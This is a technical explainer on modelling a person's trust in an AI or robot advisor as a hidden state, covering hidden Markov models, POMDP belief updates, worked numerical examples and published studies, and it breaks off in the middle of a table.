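# Modelling a person's trust in an AI advisor as a hidden state

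## The setting, and how a hidden state is inferred

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, or a bank clerk weighs a loan application alongside a predicted risk of default. Over a run of cases, the person learns how often the advice was right and becomes more or less willing to follow it. Researchers often attribute that change to trust. Nobody can observe trust directly, and asking users to rate it after every case would interrupt the work. One family of models therefore treats trust as a hidden variable. This variable changes from case to case as the person learns how the AI has performed, and an observer infers it from what the person does with the advice. Other models replace trust with the user's running estimate of the AI's accuracy, or predict the user's behaviour without a trust variable.

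Estimating trust is of practical interest because people can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much of the later modelling builds, gives examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A system with a decent estimate of its user's trust could in principle detect either problem and change how it presents its advice.

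### One round of advice

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, set out the situation as a series of rounds, each with two possible answers. In their experiment the question was whether a person with a given age, occupation and so on earned more or less than $50,000 a year. A round goes like this:

1. The user sees a case, along with anything else that bears on the decision, such as the cost of a mistake.
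2. The AI recommends one of the two answers.
3. The user gives a final answer, and in doing so accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The user learns whether that answer was correct.

Because there are only two possible answers, the user can work out from the last step whether the AI was right, even after ignoring it. Not every kind of automation allows this. In Lee and See's example, an operator who has switched an automatic pump controller to manual no longer sees how it would have performed, which may be one reason why trust fails to recover fully once a faulty machine improves. Low trust leads to disuse, which removes the experience that could restore trust. Accuracy feedback after every case keeps that experience available, but it is a demanding assumption because outside the laboratory the right answer may arrive months later or never. Li and colleagues warn that their model may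 not carry over to settings without immediate feedback.

Each round ends in one of four ways: the user accepts correct advice, rejects wrong advice, accepts wrong advice, or rejects correct advice.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the observable act of following the agent's recommendation.

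*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) lists other definitions of trust: an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They argue that if "trust" meant the behaviour, nobody could separate its effect from that of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do. The definition matters particularly for hidden-state models, because if trust were simply the act of following advice, it could be observed directly and would not need to be inferred.

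Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but run out of time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it.

Researchers measure reliance in several ways. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the recommendation, including cases in which the user would have given the same answer anyway. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer, so computing it requires recording the user's first answer before the advice appears. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment could see the recommendation when they decided, so "accepting" it there means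 agreeing with it.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for much the same failures, and keep "overtrust" and "distrust" for attitudes that exceed or fall short of what the machine can do. Over-reliance and under-reliance are judged case by case, so someone who follows every recommendation of an AI that is right three times in four over-relies in a quarter of cases, even though this may well be the best policy for someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Raees and Papangelis accept this consequence. They hold that such a user performs well but merely complies, and that appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

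### Whose estimate of what

Each round involves two estimates that are easy to confuse. The user uses the feedback to estimate how often the AI is right, which is called perceived accuracy. The system, or a researcher studying the records afterwards, uses the user's decisions to estimate the user's trust.

Suppose the AI has been right on 15 of the first 20 cases. A user who counts correctly will put its accuracy at 0.75. The system might put the probability that this user has high trust at 0.9 or at 0.3, and either would be consistent with the user's count, because the system is estimating the user's trust rather than the AI's accuracy. In a model with two trust levels, the user is at one level or the other. A 0.3 probability of high trust therefore reflects the system's uncertainty about which level the user is at, and doesn't mean that the user trusts the AI 30 per cent.

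On Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine underlie trust in it, so a falling tally should eventually lower trust. But a hidden-state model needs only some regularity in how trust tends to change after good and bad advice, so the user doesn't have to keep a tally.

### Hidden Markov models

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), we cannot see the states, only an observation that each one produces. The textbook chapter *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains the idea with a puzzle from Jason Eisner. A climatologist in 2799 has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but has a diary of how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. The weather, hot or cold, is the hidden state, and the diary entry is the observation.

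In their example, the first day is hot with probability 0.8, and Eisner eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. If the first entry is a three, "hot" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and "cold" a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing 0.32 by the total of 0.34 gives a 0.94 probability that the day was hot. If the next entry is a one, which is more likely on a cold day, the probability that the second day was hot is only 0.37, after allowing for the chance that the weather changed overnight.

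In this setting, trust replaces the weather, and a record of accepted and rejected advice replaces the diary. The model needs a starting distribution over trust levels, a transition model that gives the probability of moving from one level to another between cases, and an observation model that gives the probability of each visible behaviour at each level. The textbook version makes the simplifying assumptions that trust on this case depends only on trust on the last, and that the decision depends only on present trust. Li and colleagues relax both assumptions by letting the case and the previous feedback also affect the transition and the decision.

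Psychology offers some guidance on what these parts should contain. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 127 experimental studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable, general tendency to trust automation, which *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) links to age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, including the user's self-confidence and, for a driver, the weather and the road. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, explain that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which the person brings to the first encounter, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

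Li and colleagues build their HMM along these lines. The user's background represents disposition and the first case represents situation, and together they set the starting distribution. The model leaves out initial learned trust because the participants had never used the AI before. After the first case, the transition model uses the current case to represent situation and the last round's feedback to represent dynamic learned trust.

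Researchers estimate the probabilities from data on earlier users. These data include users' decisions but not their trust levels, so researchers look for the probabilities that make the recorded decisions most likely. They usually use the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states under the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from those states. After fitting the model, researchers label a state "high trust" based on the pattern of behaviour it best accounts for.

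### POMDPs and the update rule

An HMM is enough for inferring trust and predicting the next decision. It has no place for a choice or a goal. For a system that is to do something about the user's trust, researchers turn to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduced to artificial intelligence from operations research, with a lost robot in an office building as their example. They write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Read for trust, the parts are:

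- S, the set of hidden states: here, levels of trust.
- A, the set of actions: for instance, how much of its evidence the system shows.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition model: the probability of moving from trust level s to s′ after action a.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of possible observations: accepting or rejecting the advice.
- O(o | s′, a), the observation model: the probability of behaviour o at trust level s′ after action a.

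Many authors add a discount factor γ, which sets how heavily future rewards count relative to immediate ones. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, compare the POMDP with two simpler models. A standard HMM leaves out the effect of the system's actions on the user, while an ordinary Markov decision process includes actions but assumes that the state is visible. A POMDP includes both actions and a hidden state.

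Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023) treat trust as partially observable in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, because a person's decisions carry some information about it but never enough for certainty. The system therefore uses a belief state b, which gives a probability for every trust level, as its trust estimate. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent also has to take its own uncertainty into account, which it could not do if it kept only the most likely level. A system that puts the probability of high trust at 51 per cent has reason to gather more evidence before it acts, whereas one that puts it at 99 per cent does not. They also note that if the belief state is computed correctly, no further detail about past rounds would improve the estimate of current trust.

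After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ follows from the old one by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right forecasts the probability of each trust level s′. It adds up the probabilities of moving to s′ from every level s, each weighted by the probability that trust was at s. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the levels at which the observed behaviour was likely. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to one. This total is the probability that the model assigned to the observed behaviour before it happened.

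### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Trust is either high or low, and each has probability 0.5 at the start. A user with high trust accepts advice with probability 0.9, and a user with low trust accepts it with probability 0.5.

The user accepts the first recommendation. High trust gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and low trust a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of high trust is now 0.45 / 0.70, or 0.643.

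The person then learns whether the advice was right. Suppose that after wrong advice, high trust stays high with probability 0.6 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.05. The probability of high trust then falls from 0.643 to 0.643 × 0.6 + 0.357 × 0.05 = 0.404. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2 after correct advice, the probability of high trust instead rises to 0.643 × 0.95 + 0.357 × 0.2 = 0.682.

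To predict the next decision, weight the two acceptance rates by these probabilities. After wrong advice the chance of acceptance is 0.404 × 0.9 + 0.596 × 0.5 = 0.66, and after right advice it is 0.77. The same arithmetic covers a user who rejects the first recommendation:

| First decision | Advice proves | High trust, after the decision | High trust, after the feedback | Chance of accepting next time |
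|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | right | 0.643 | 0.682 | 0.77 |
| Accepts | wrong | 0.643 | 0.404 | 0.66 |
| Rejects | right | 0.167 | 0.325 | 0.63 |
| Rejects | wrong | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.56 |

A rejection moves the estimate much further than an acceptance does. Rejecting is five times as likely under low trust as under high trust, whereas accepting is only 1.8 times as likely under high trust as under low. Acceptance is weak evidence of high trust because the model assumes that low-trust users still accept half the time. The last column also varies less than the one before it, because at these acceptance rates the prediction always stays between 0.5 and 0.9. Even a large change in estimated trust therefore changes expected behaviour only modestly, and an observer would need many rounds to check whether the estimate was any good.

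### Evidence, input and the order of steps

The user's behaviour is evidence about trust because its probability differs between trust levels. Feedback on whether the AI was right changes the user's trust from then on, so it belongs in the transition model as an input. It is not evidence of how much the user trusted the AI when deciding, because the AI is equally likely to be right about a given case whatever the user's level of trust.

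In the notation of the update rule, the decision is the observation o and the feedback is the action a. "Action" is an awkward name for feedback, since a system doesn't choose to be wrong. Akash and colleagues use it anyway. Their "actions" combine the current recommendation, the reliability of the previous one, and the level of detail on the screen, which the system controls. Li and colleagues define feedback as both whether the AI was right and whether the user had accepted its advice. In their model, each decision is therefore evidence about trust in its own round and part of the input that updates trust for the next round.

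The update rule forecasts first and then weighs the evidence, while the worked example began with the evidence. The two agree because the first decision comes before any feedback, so there is no change in trust to forecast until the second round. Suppose the user who accepted advice that proved wrong accepts again. The forecast is 0.404 for high trust and 0.596 for low. Multiplying these by the chances of acceptance, 0.9 and 0.5, gives 0.363 and 0.298. They add up to 0.66, the overall chance of acceptance already calculated, and the probability of high trust rises from 0.404 to 0.549.

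Reversing the steps within a round gives the wrong answer. Applying the bad news first lowers the probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.325, and the acceptance then raises it to 0.464 instead of the correct 0.404. This order treats the user as having accepted the advice after learning that it was wrong. Some modellers tie each observation to the state before the transition instead of the state after it. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this is harmless, since such a model can be converted into the standard form by using a larger set of states.

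## Trust as a few discrete levels

The worked example used two levels of trust to keep the arithmetic short, and many published models also use only two. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, note that probabilistic models often treat trust as a discrete hidden state, usually with just two values. This seems crude, since people presumably have more than two levels of trust in machines. The main advantages of using a few levels are that they can represent trust that lasts a long time and then collapses, and that they give a system a state simple enough to plan with.

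### The case for a few levels

A transition model has separate probabilities for keeping trust, losing it and regaining it. If a user with high trust always keeps it after the advisor succeeds but keeps it with probability 0.7 after the advisor fails, the user can lose high trust after one failure, even following a long run of successes.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated such probabilities in a simulated hospital. On each of 60 trials, participants could send a robot to deliver medicines by itself, which worked three times in four, or steer it by remote control. After a failure the robot displayed one of four messages. The fitted probability of high trust on the next trial depended on what had just happened:

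| What happened | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| It failed and gave a short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| It failed and gave a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| It failed, apologised and promised to do better | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| It failed and denied responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| The participant steered it | 0.14 | 0 |

Both levels tend to last, and trust moves between them in a single step. Participants with low trust sent the robot off alone only about half the time, and steering it themselves never restored their trust. Their chance of regaining high trust on any one trial is therefore 7 to 9 per cent, so a spell of low trust lasts 11 to 14 trials on average. High trust lasts longer than that on easy deliveries and less time on hard ones, where even trusting participants sometimes took the controls.

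The data came from only 16 people. Even if they had always sent the robot alone, there would have been only about 240 failures to divide among four messages and two levels of trust. The ranking of the messages is therefore shaky, and a fitted probability of 1 or 0 doesn't imply certainty.

The planning argument is easiest to see in the 2024 experiment, where a robot picks objects off grocery shelves while a person watches. For each object, the robot can try alone or ask for help, and if it tries, the person can let it go ahead or step in. The team gets 3 points for an unaided success, 1 if the robot asks for help and 0 if the person steps in, and loses 4 for a failure. If only the current object mattered and the person would let the robot try, the robot should ask for help whenever its chance of success was below five in seven. But a failure can also lower the person's trust, and people with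 low trust step in more often, which earns the team no points. To account for this later effect, the robot needs an estimate of the person's trust and a model of how its actions change that trust.

Mangalindan and colleagues start with a hidden Markov model that has inputs, and divide the inputs into two groups. The first, whether the robot tries or asks, becomes the robot's action. The second, the difficulty of the object and the last experience, joins trust in the state. This makes eight states, but only trust is hidden, so the robot's uncertainty is a single number, the probability of high trust. The researchers can then compute the best action for each value on a grid between 0 and 1. They would need two numbers for three levels of trust, and five for six levels.

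The published formula for updating this number is simplified: it includes the forecasting step of the update rule but leaves out the step that weighs evidence. When a supervisor steps in, the model counts this as a bad experience that changes trust from then on, but the formula doesn't treat it as evidence that trust was already low.

### Akash and colleagues' model of trust and workload

Akash and colleagues' model is closer to the setting of this report's opening, because its user receives a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, choosing light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added another 20. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. Half the buildings contained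 gunmen. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, but participants did not know this rate.

Each participant did three missions of 15 buildings, with a different level of transparency in each mission. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had found gunmen and recommended which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building. 221 people completed the study online, and the researchers dropped 25 of them for very slow responses. The remaining 196 people completed 588 missions and made 8,820 decisions.

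The hidden state has two parts, trust and mental workload, and each is either low or high. Workload is there because more detail on the screen may help people judge the advice but also takes effort to read. The input at each building combines three things:

- the current recommendation, light or heavy armour;
- the participant's last experience, "reliable" if the previous recommendation was right and "faulty" if it was wrong;
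- the transparency level, low, medium or high.

These make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible inputs. The observations are response time and whether the participant's choice agreed with the recommendation (compliance).

Akash and colleagues assume that, given the input, trust and workload change independently of each other. They also assume that compliance depends only on trust, and response time only on workload. Together these assumptions let them fit trust and workload as two separate models. The trust model has 27 free parameters:

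- 24 for transitions. For each of the 12 inputs and each of the two current levels, the model needs the probability that trust will be high next. The probability that it will be low is whatever remains.
- 2 for observations, namely the probability of agreement at each level of trust.
- 1 for the starting probability of high trust.

Without the independence assumption, trust and workload would form a single chain with four states. Each state would have three free transition probabilities for each input, for a total of 144, compared with 48 for the two separate models.

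Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other. A later study of driving, *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020), models the two as coupled. But *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) keeps them separate, citing earlier work that suggests the coupling is weak.

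The model also simplifies experience, defining it by whether the last recommendation was right, regardless of whether the participant followed it. Someone who followed a bad recommendation and was injured therefore has the same "faulty" experience as someone who ignored it and was unharmed.

To fit the trust model, the researchers used an extended form of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which is the name for expectation-maximisation when applied to hidden Markov models. Response times are continuous and have a long tail of slow answers, so for workload they used a distribution that adds an exponential delay to a normal one, and found its parameters with a genetic algorithm. The main estimates were:

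| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: probability at the start | 0.129 | 0.871 |
| Trust: probability of agreeing with the robot | 0.003 | 0.979 |
| Workload: probability at the start | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| Workload: average response time | 0.70 s | 2.97 s |

### What the fit implies about faulty advice

The agreement probabilities are so extreme that one decision is nearly enough to identify the participant's trust level. Starting from even odds, an acceptance raises the probability of high trust to 0.997 and a rejection lowers it to 0.021. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, these probabilities were 0.643 and 0.167. In this fit, "high trust" therefore means little more than that the participant agreed with the robot about the current building, and the model mainly adds a forecast of whether they will agree about the next one.

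A faulty recommendation seems to have made little difference to trust when the robot next recommended heavy armour. The probability of moving to high trust was then above 0.91, whether the last recommendation had been reliable or faulty. When the robot recommended light armour, participants were less likely to move to high trust or to stay there. Akash and colleagues attribute this to caution, since wrongly accepting light armour wastes 20 seconds, compared with 4 for heavy armour.

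The effect of showing more information also varied. High transparency was usually the most likely to move a participant from high trust to low, except when a heavy-armour recommendation followed a faulty one. The researchers regard this drop in trust as useful because the thermal images let people catch bad advice. Low transparency was usually the least likely to lift a participant out of low trust, but it could be best at preserving high trust when the last recommendation had been reliable and the robot now recommended light armour. *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Polson and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from an earlier version of the model, in which higher transparency tended to raise low trust and reduce high trust. That version used data from 79 participants, as Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) report in the second part of the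 same work.

These movements may not all be changes in trust. When a robot that is right 70 per cent of the time recommends light armour, following it takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always takes 7. The robot would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time for its light-armour advice to be worth following blindly. Someone who knew the robot's accuracy and had nothing else to go on would therefore do best to wear heavy armour in every building. They would accept every heavy-armour recommendation and reject every light-armour one without changing their opinion of the robot, but the fitted model would show their trust jumping between high and low as the recommendations changed.

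The delivery experiment raises a similar doubt. Participants earned 30 points for steering the robot themselves. If they sent it alone, they gained 50 points when it succeeded and lost 100 when it failed, an average gain of only 12.5. Some of what looks like persistent low trust could come from participants who had worked out that steering earned more on average, although it also took more effort.

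### Li and colleagues' three-part model

In the model that Li and colleagues propose, regressions take the place of a table of transition probabilities. This makes room for many more inputs, including ones such as age that can take many values. Write zₜ for the user's trust level on case t, which is one of K levels, and dₜ for the decision to accept or reject. The context xₜ describes the case and the penalty for a wrong answer, o is the user's background, and eₜ is the feedback. The three parts are:

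- Initial trust: P(z₁ = k | x₁, o)
- Trust dynamics: P(zₜ = k′ | zₜ₋₁ = k, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)
- Decision: P(dₜ = accept | zₜ = k, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The three parts correspond to the starting distribution, the transition model and the observation model. Each is a logistic regression, which multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Li and colleagues use the multinomial version, which handles more than two outcomes, for initial trust and trust dynamics.

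In their income-guessing experiment, the context is the penalty and seven facts about the person whose income the user must guess. The background comes from a survey at the end about age, gender, education and familiarity with AI and programming.

With cₜ set to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the four kinds of feedback are:

| | AI right (cₜ = 1) | AI wrong (cₜ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepted | Appropriate acceptance | Inappropriate acceptance |
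| User rejected | Inappropriate rejection | Appropriate rejection |

Including the user's decision removes the limitation in Akash and colleagues' definition of experience, because an AI error can then affect a user who followed the advice differently from one who ignored it.

For N users and T cases each, the quantity to maximise in fitting the regression weights is the log-likelihood:

L = Σⱼ log Σ_z [ P(z₁ | x₁, o) × ∏ₜ₌₂ᵀ P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁) × ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ P(dₜ | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁) ]

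The outer sum runs over users j = 1 to N, and every variable inside it belongs to user j. The inner sum runs over every sequence of trust levels the user could have gone through. With three levels and 20 cases, each user has about 3.5 billion such sequences.

Expectation-maximisation fits the model without listing every possible sequence of trust levels. Each time it refits the three regressions, it weights every possible trust level, and every possible move between levels, by its estimated probability. The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a different starting guess may produce different levels.

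Li and colleagues infer a new user's trust with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of trust levels given the user's record. It works forward through the cases, and for each level it keeps only the most probable path that ends there. With three levels, this takes nine comparisons per case. At the end, it picks the most probable of the three remaining paths and traces it back to the start. To predict the next decision, the researchers take the most likely next level and then the most likely decision at that level.

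Using only the most likely level is simpler than keeping a probability for every level, but it loses information. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the user's next trust level will be low with probability 0.4, medium with 0.3 and high with 0.3. Suppose also that users accept advice with probability 0.2 at the low level, 0.7 at medium and 0.9 at high. The most likely level is low, so the model predicts rejection. Averaging over all three levels gives a 0.56 chance of acceptance, so acceptance is the better prediction.

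### Choosing and naming the levels

Akash and colleagues fixed the number of levels at two in advance, as did the researchers in both robot studies. Li and colleagues instead tried every number from two to six. The likelihood alone can't decide between them, because a model with an extra level can always match a smaller one by leaving that level unused. They therefore used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each free parameter. In the version where a higher score is better, it is

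BIC = log-likelihood − (p / 2) × log n

where p is the number of free parameters and n the number of observations. If n is the 4,900 decisions in their data, each additional parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by a little over 4 to be worth including. The number of parameters grows quickly. Even without any inputs, a chain with K levels needs K(K − 1) free transition probabilities, which is two for two levels, six for three and thirty for six. Three levels had the best score.

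The criterion picks the number of levels that best balances fit to the decisions against model complexity, so a best fit with three levels doesn't mean that people have three levels of trust. Some of what the levels capture may be differences between people. If half the users accept nearly everything and the other half accept very little, a single model fitted to everyone can represent the two groups as two very persistent levels, even if nobody's trust ever changes. Such groups may well exist. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* divides participants in the armour task into clusters and finds that two separate models describe them best, one for "Followers", who readily trust automation, and one for "Preservers", who don't.

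The fitted levels are numbered arbitrarily, since swapping levels 1 and 3 throughout the model would not change any prediction. To name them, Li and colleagues set every user's trust level to each of the three values in turn and calculate the average probability of acceptance. They call the level with the lowest average "low", the next "medium" and the highest "high".

If "high trust" is defined as the level at which users accept more advice, then the fact that users with high trust accept more advice is not a discovery. Mangalindan and colleagues list among their findings that people more often send the delivery robot out alone when their trust is high, but in a model fitted only to what people did, this follows largely from how the levels are named. How the levels respond to feedback is more informative, because the naming doesn't determine it.

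Only some of those responses look like trust. In Li and colleagues' fit, users at the high level who had accepted advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice proved right than if it proved wrong. But users at the low level who had accepted advice were also more likely to stay there if it proved right, by 19 points, which taken literally means that good advice kept them distrustful. Since users at the low level accept advice least often, there may have been too few of these cases for a reliable estimate.

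The names of the levels also mean different things in different studies. "Low trust" in the armour task means almost never agreeing with the robot, while in the delivery task it means sending the robot out alone about half the time. The probability of high trust at the start was 0.87 for the armour task and 0.06 for the delivery task. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that their participants' age and the failures they saw during practice may explain the low figure. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because a participant who used the delivery robot half the time would count as having low trust there and would spend a good part of the armour task at high trust.

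### When feedback changes reliance but not trust

In Li and colleagues' model, the last feedback, eₜ₋₁, appears in both the decision part and the trust dynamics. It can therefore move the user to another level of trust, or change how likely they are to accept advice while their trust stays at the same level. For example, a user who has just been misled might check the next recommendation more carefully without changing their general attitude to the AI.

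Suppose that users at medium trust accept advice with probability 0.8 after the AI has been right and 0.6 after it has been wrong. An error then makes these users less likely to accept advice even if their trust stays at medium. In Akash and colleagues' model, the decision depends only on trust, so the same drop in acceptance must be explained by a loss of trust. With their fitted agreement rates, the probability of high trust would have to fall from 0.82 to 0.61.

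The models also differ in how they handle the case itself:

| Study | Trust levels | What changes trust | What else affects the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour advice (Akash and colleagues) | 2 | Current recommendation, last recommendation's reliability, transparency | Nothing |
| Shelf picking (Mangalindan and colleagues) | 2 | Robot's action, difficulty, experience | Difficulty |
| Medicine delivery (Mangalindan and colleagues) | 2 | User's choice, outcome, robot's message | Difficulty |
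| Income guesses (Li and colleagues) | 3 | Current case, last feedback | Current case, last feedback |

In the delivery model, someone who takes over a difficult delivery may not have lost any trust in the robot. In the armour model, a participant who turns down a risky recommendation almost always counts as having low trust at that moment.

Li and colleagues' arrangement is the most flexible, and their model predicted decisions significantly worse when they removed feedback from either part. With this flexibility, however, the record of decisions doesn't directly show how much of a fall in acceptance after an error came through trust. The fitting procedure divides the fall between the two routes according to how long it lasts and what else the user does.

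### Levels or a continuum

Jeevanandam and Jain object to discrete levels on two grounds. Trust can vary along a continuum, they argue, and probabilistic models of this kind need a lot of data because they have so many parameters. Jain had earlier helped to build the armour model. The new model, for drivers who can switch a car's automation on and off, has 12 parameters and lets trust take any value. Trust changes a little at each one-second step according to

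T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

where d is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 otherwise. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, if perceived risk is below one, or if workload is above one. Three equations with three parameters each, plus three thresholds, make up the 12.

The thresholds weaken the argument from sudden loss, because reliance can change suddenly when trust has hardly moved. For example, a driver whose threshold is 0.5 may switch the automation off when their trust slips from 0.51 to 0.49.

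Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a separate model to each of 16 drivers, and about eight minutes of driving can be enough to fit one person's model. This is partly because drivers rated their trust, risk and workload whenever the car stopped at certain junctions. These ratings provide direct information for the fitting, which the two-level models don't use. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust falls gradually or all at once after an error.

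Enough discrete levels could approximate a continuum as closely as needed, but the model would have many more transition probabilities. With the armour task's 12 inputs, going from two levels of trust to five would raise the number from 24 to 240.

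## Trust as a running estimate of accuracy

A continuous model can avoid that growth in parameters by treating trust as a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. One such model needs four parameters per user, whereas the armour model needed 27 for trust alone. We can also use probability theory to work out what someone who weighed every outcome fairly would conclude from the same record, and compare the user's trust with that benchmark. A running estimate also explains why trust in a steady AI settles down, because each new result changes the estimate less as the record grows.

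If trust is a running estimate of accuracy, an observer who knows all the feedback a user has received only has to infer the user's starting trust and how strongly they react to successes and failures. Together with the feedback, these determine the user's trust completely. In a hidden Markov model, trust also changes partly by chance, so an observer who knows all the feedback still needs the user's behaviour to estimate their trust.

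### Early continuous models

Lee and Moray modelled trust as a time series in 1992. Their model, as Guo and Yang (2020) describe it in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculates present trust from trust a moment earlier, task performance, and any failures of the automation. The model is linear, so each input raises or lowers trust in proportion to its size.

Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (2015), short for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, adds evidence from the user's behaviour. It applies to a person who supervises a robot and can take over the controls. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, divides the interaction into windows of a few seconds and gives the expected trust in window k as

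T(k) = T(k−1) + b + m·p(k) + d·[p(k) − p(k−1)]

where p is the robot's performance, from 0 to 1, and b, m and d are weights fitted to each user. Performance provides a forecast, and the user's behaviour then corrects it, as in the update rule for hidden states. The behaviour includes taking over, pressing a button to report that trust has gone up or down, and occasionally rating trust directly. To do the arithmetic, Xu splits the range from 0 to 1 into 300 narrow bins, so in practice this continuous model is a discrete one with 300 levels. It avoids a huge table of transition probabilities because one short formula generates them all.

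For one user, with three-second windows, the fitted weights were b = −0.0089, m = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. While the robot performed well, expected trust rose by 0.0064 per window. When the robot first failed, trust fell by 0.0118, and it fell by another 0.0089 in each further window of failure. Xu points out that continuing failure lowered this user's trust by 38 per cent more than good performance raised it, and noticed similar attitudes in many other participants.

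These steps are the same size whatever the current level of trust, so performance alone doesn't make trust settle at an intermediate level. If the robot performed well in a share r of windows, this user's trust would change by −0.0089 + 0.0153r per window on average. Trust would drift up towards 1 if r were above 58 per cent and down towards 0 if it were below. In OPTIMo, only the evidence from the user's behaviour can keep the estimate between these extremes.

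The same user would almost certainly take over at a steady trust level of 0.80 and almost never at 0.87. A takeover is therefore strong evidence of which side of this narrow range the user's trust is on.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people who supervised a robot as it steered along terrain boundaries. He fitted the model to the first five sessions and used it to predict each person's trust ratings in the next five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight, was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. Lee and Moray's model had an error of about 0.3 when Xu fitted it to each person separately, but only 0.14 when he fitted one version to everybody. Individual fits of the older model were bound to be unstable with only five ratings per person, whereas OPTIMo could also learn from takeovers and button presses.

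### Guo and Yang's Beta model

Guo and Yang leave out behaviour and predict trust from the robot's record and some of the user's own ratings. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean, which serves as the predicted trust, is

trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds fixed weights wₛ to α after each success and w_f to β after each failure. The distribution gets narrower as α + β grows. The model's four parameters are these two weights and the starting values of α and β.

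Guo and Yang use wₛ = 20 and w_f = 50 for illustration. If a user starts at Beta(60, 40), trust is 60/100 = 0.60. A success raises it to 80/120 = 0.667, while a failure lowers it to 60/150 = 0.40.

We can rewrite the same update to show how far trust moves each time. With D = α + β before the result:

- after a success, new trust = trust + [wₛ / (D + wₛ)] × (1 − trust)
- after a failure, new trust = trust − [w_f / (D + w_f)] × trust

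Trust moves a fraction of the way towards 1 after a success and towards 0 after a failure. For the first case, the fraction is 20/120, or a sixth, for a success and 50/150, or a third, for a failure. Both fractions shrink as D grows, and D grows with every case. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the next result has these effects:

| Cases so far | Trust now | After a success | After a failure |
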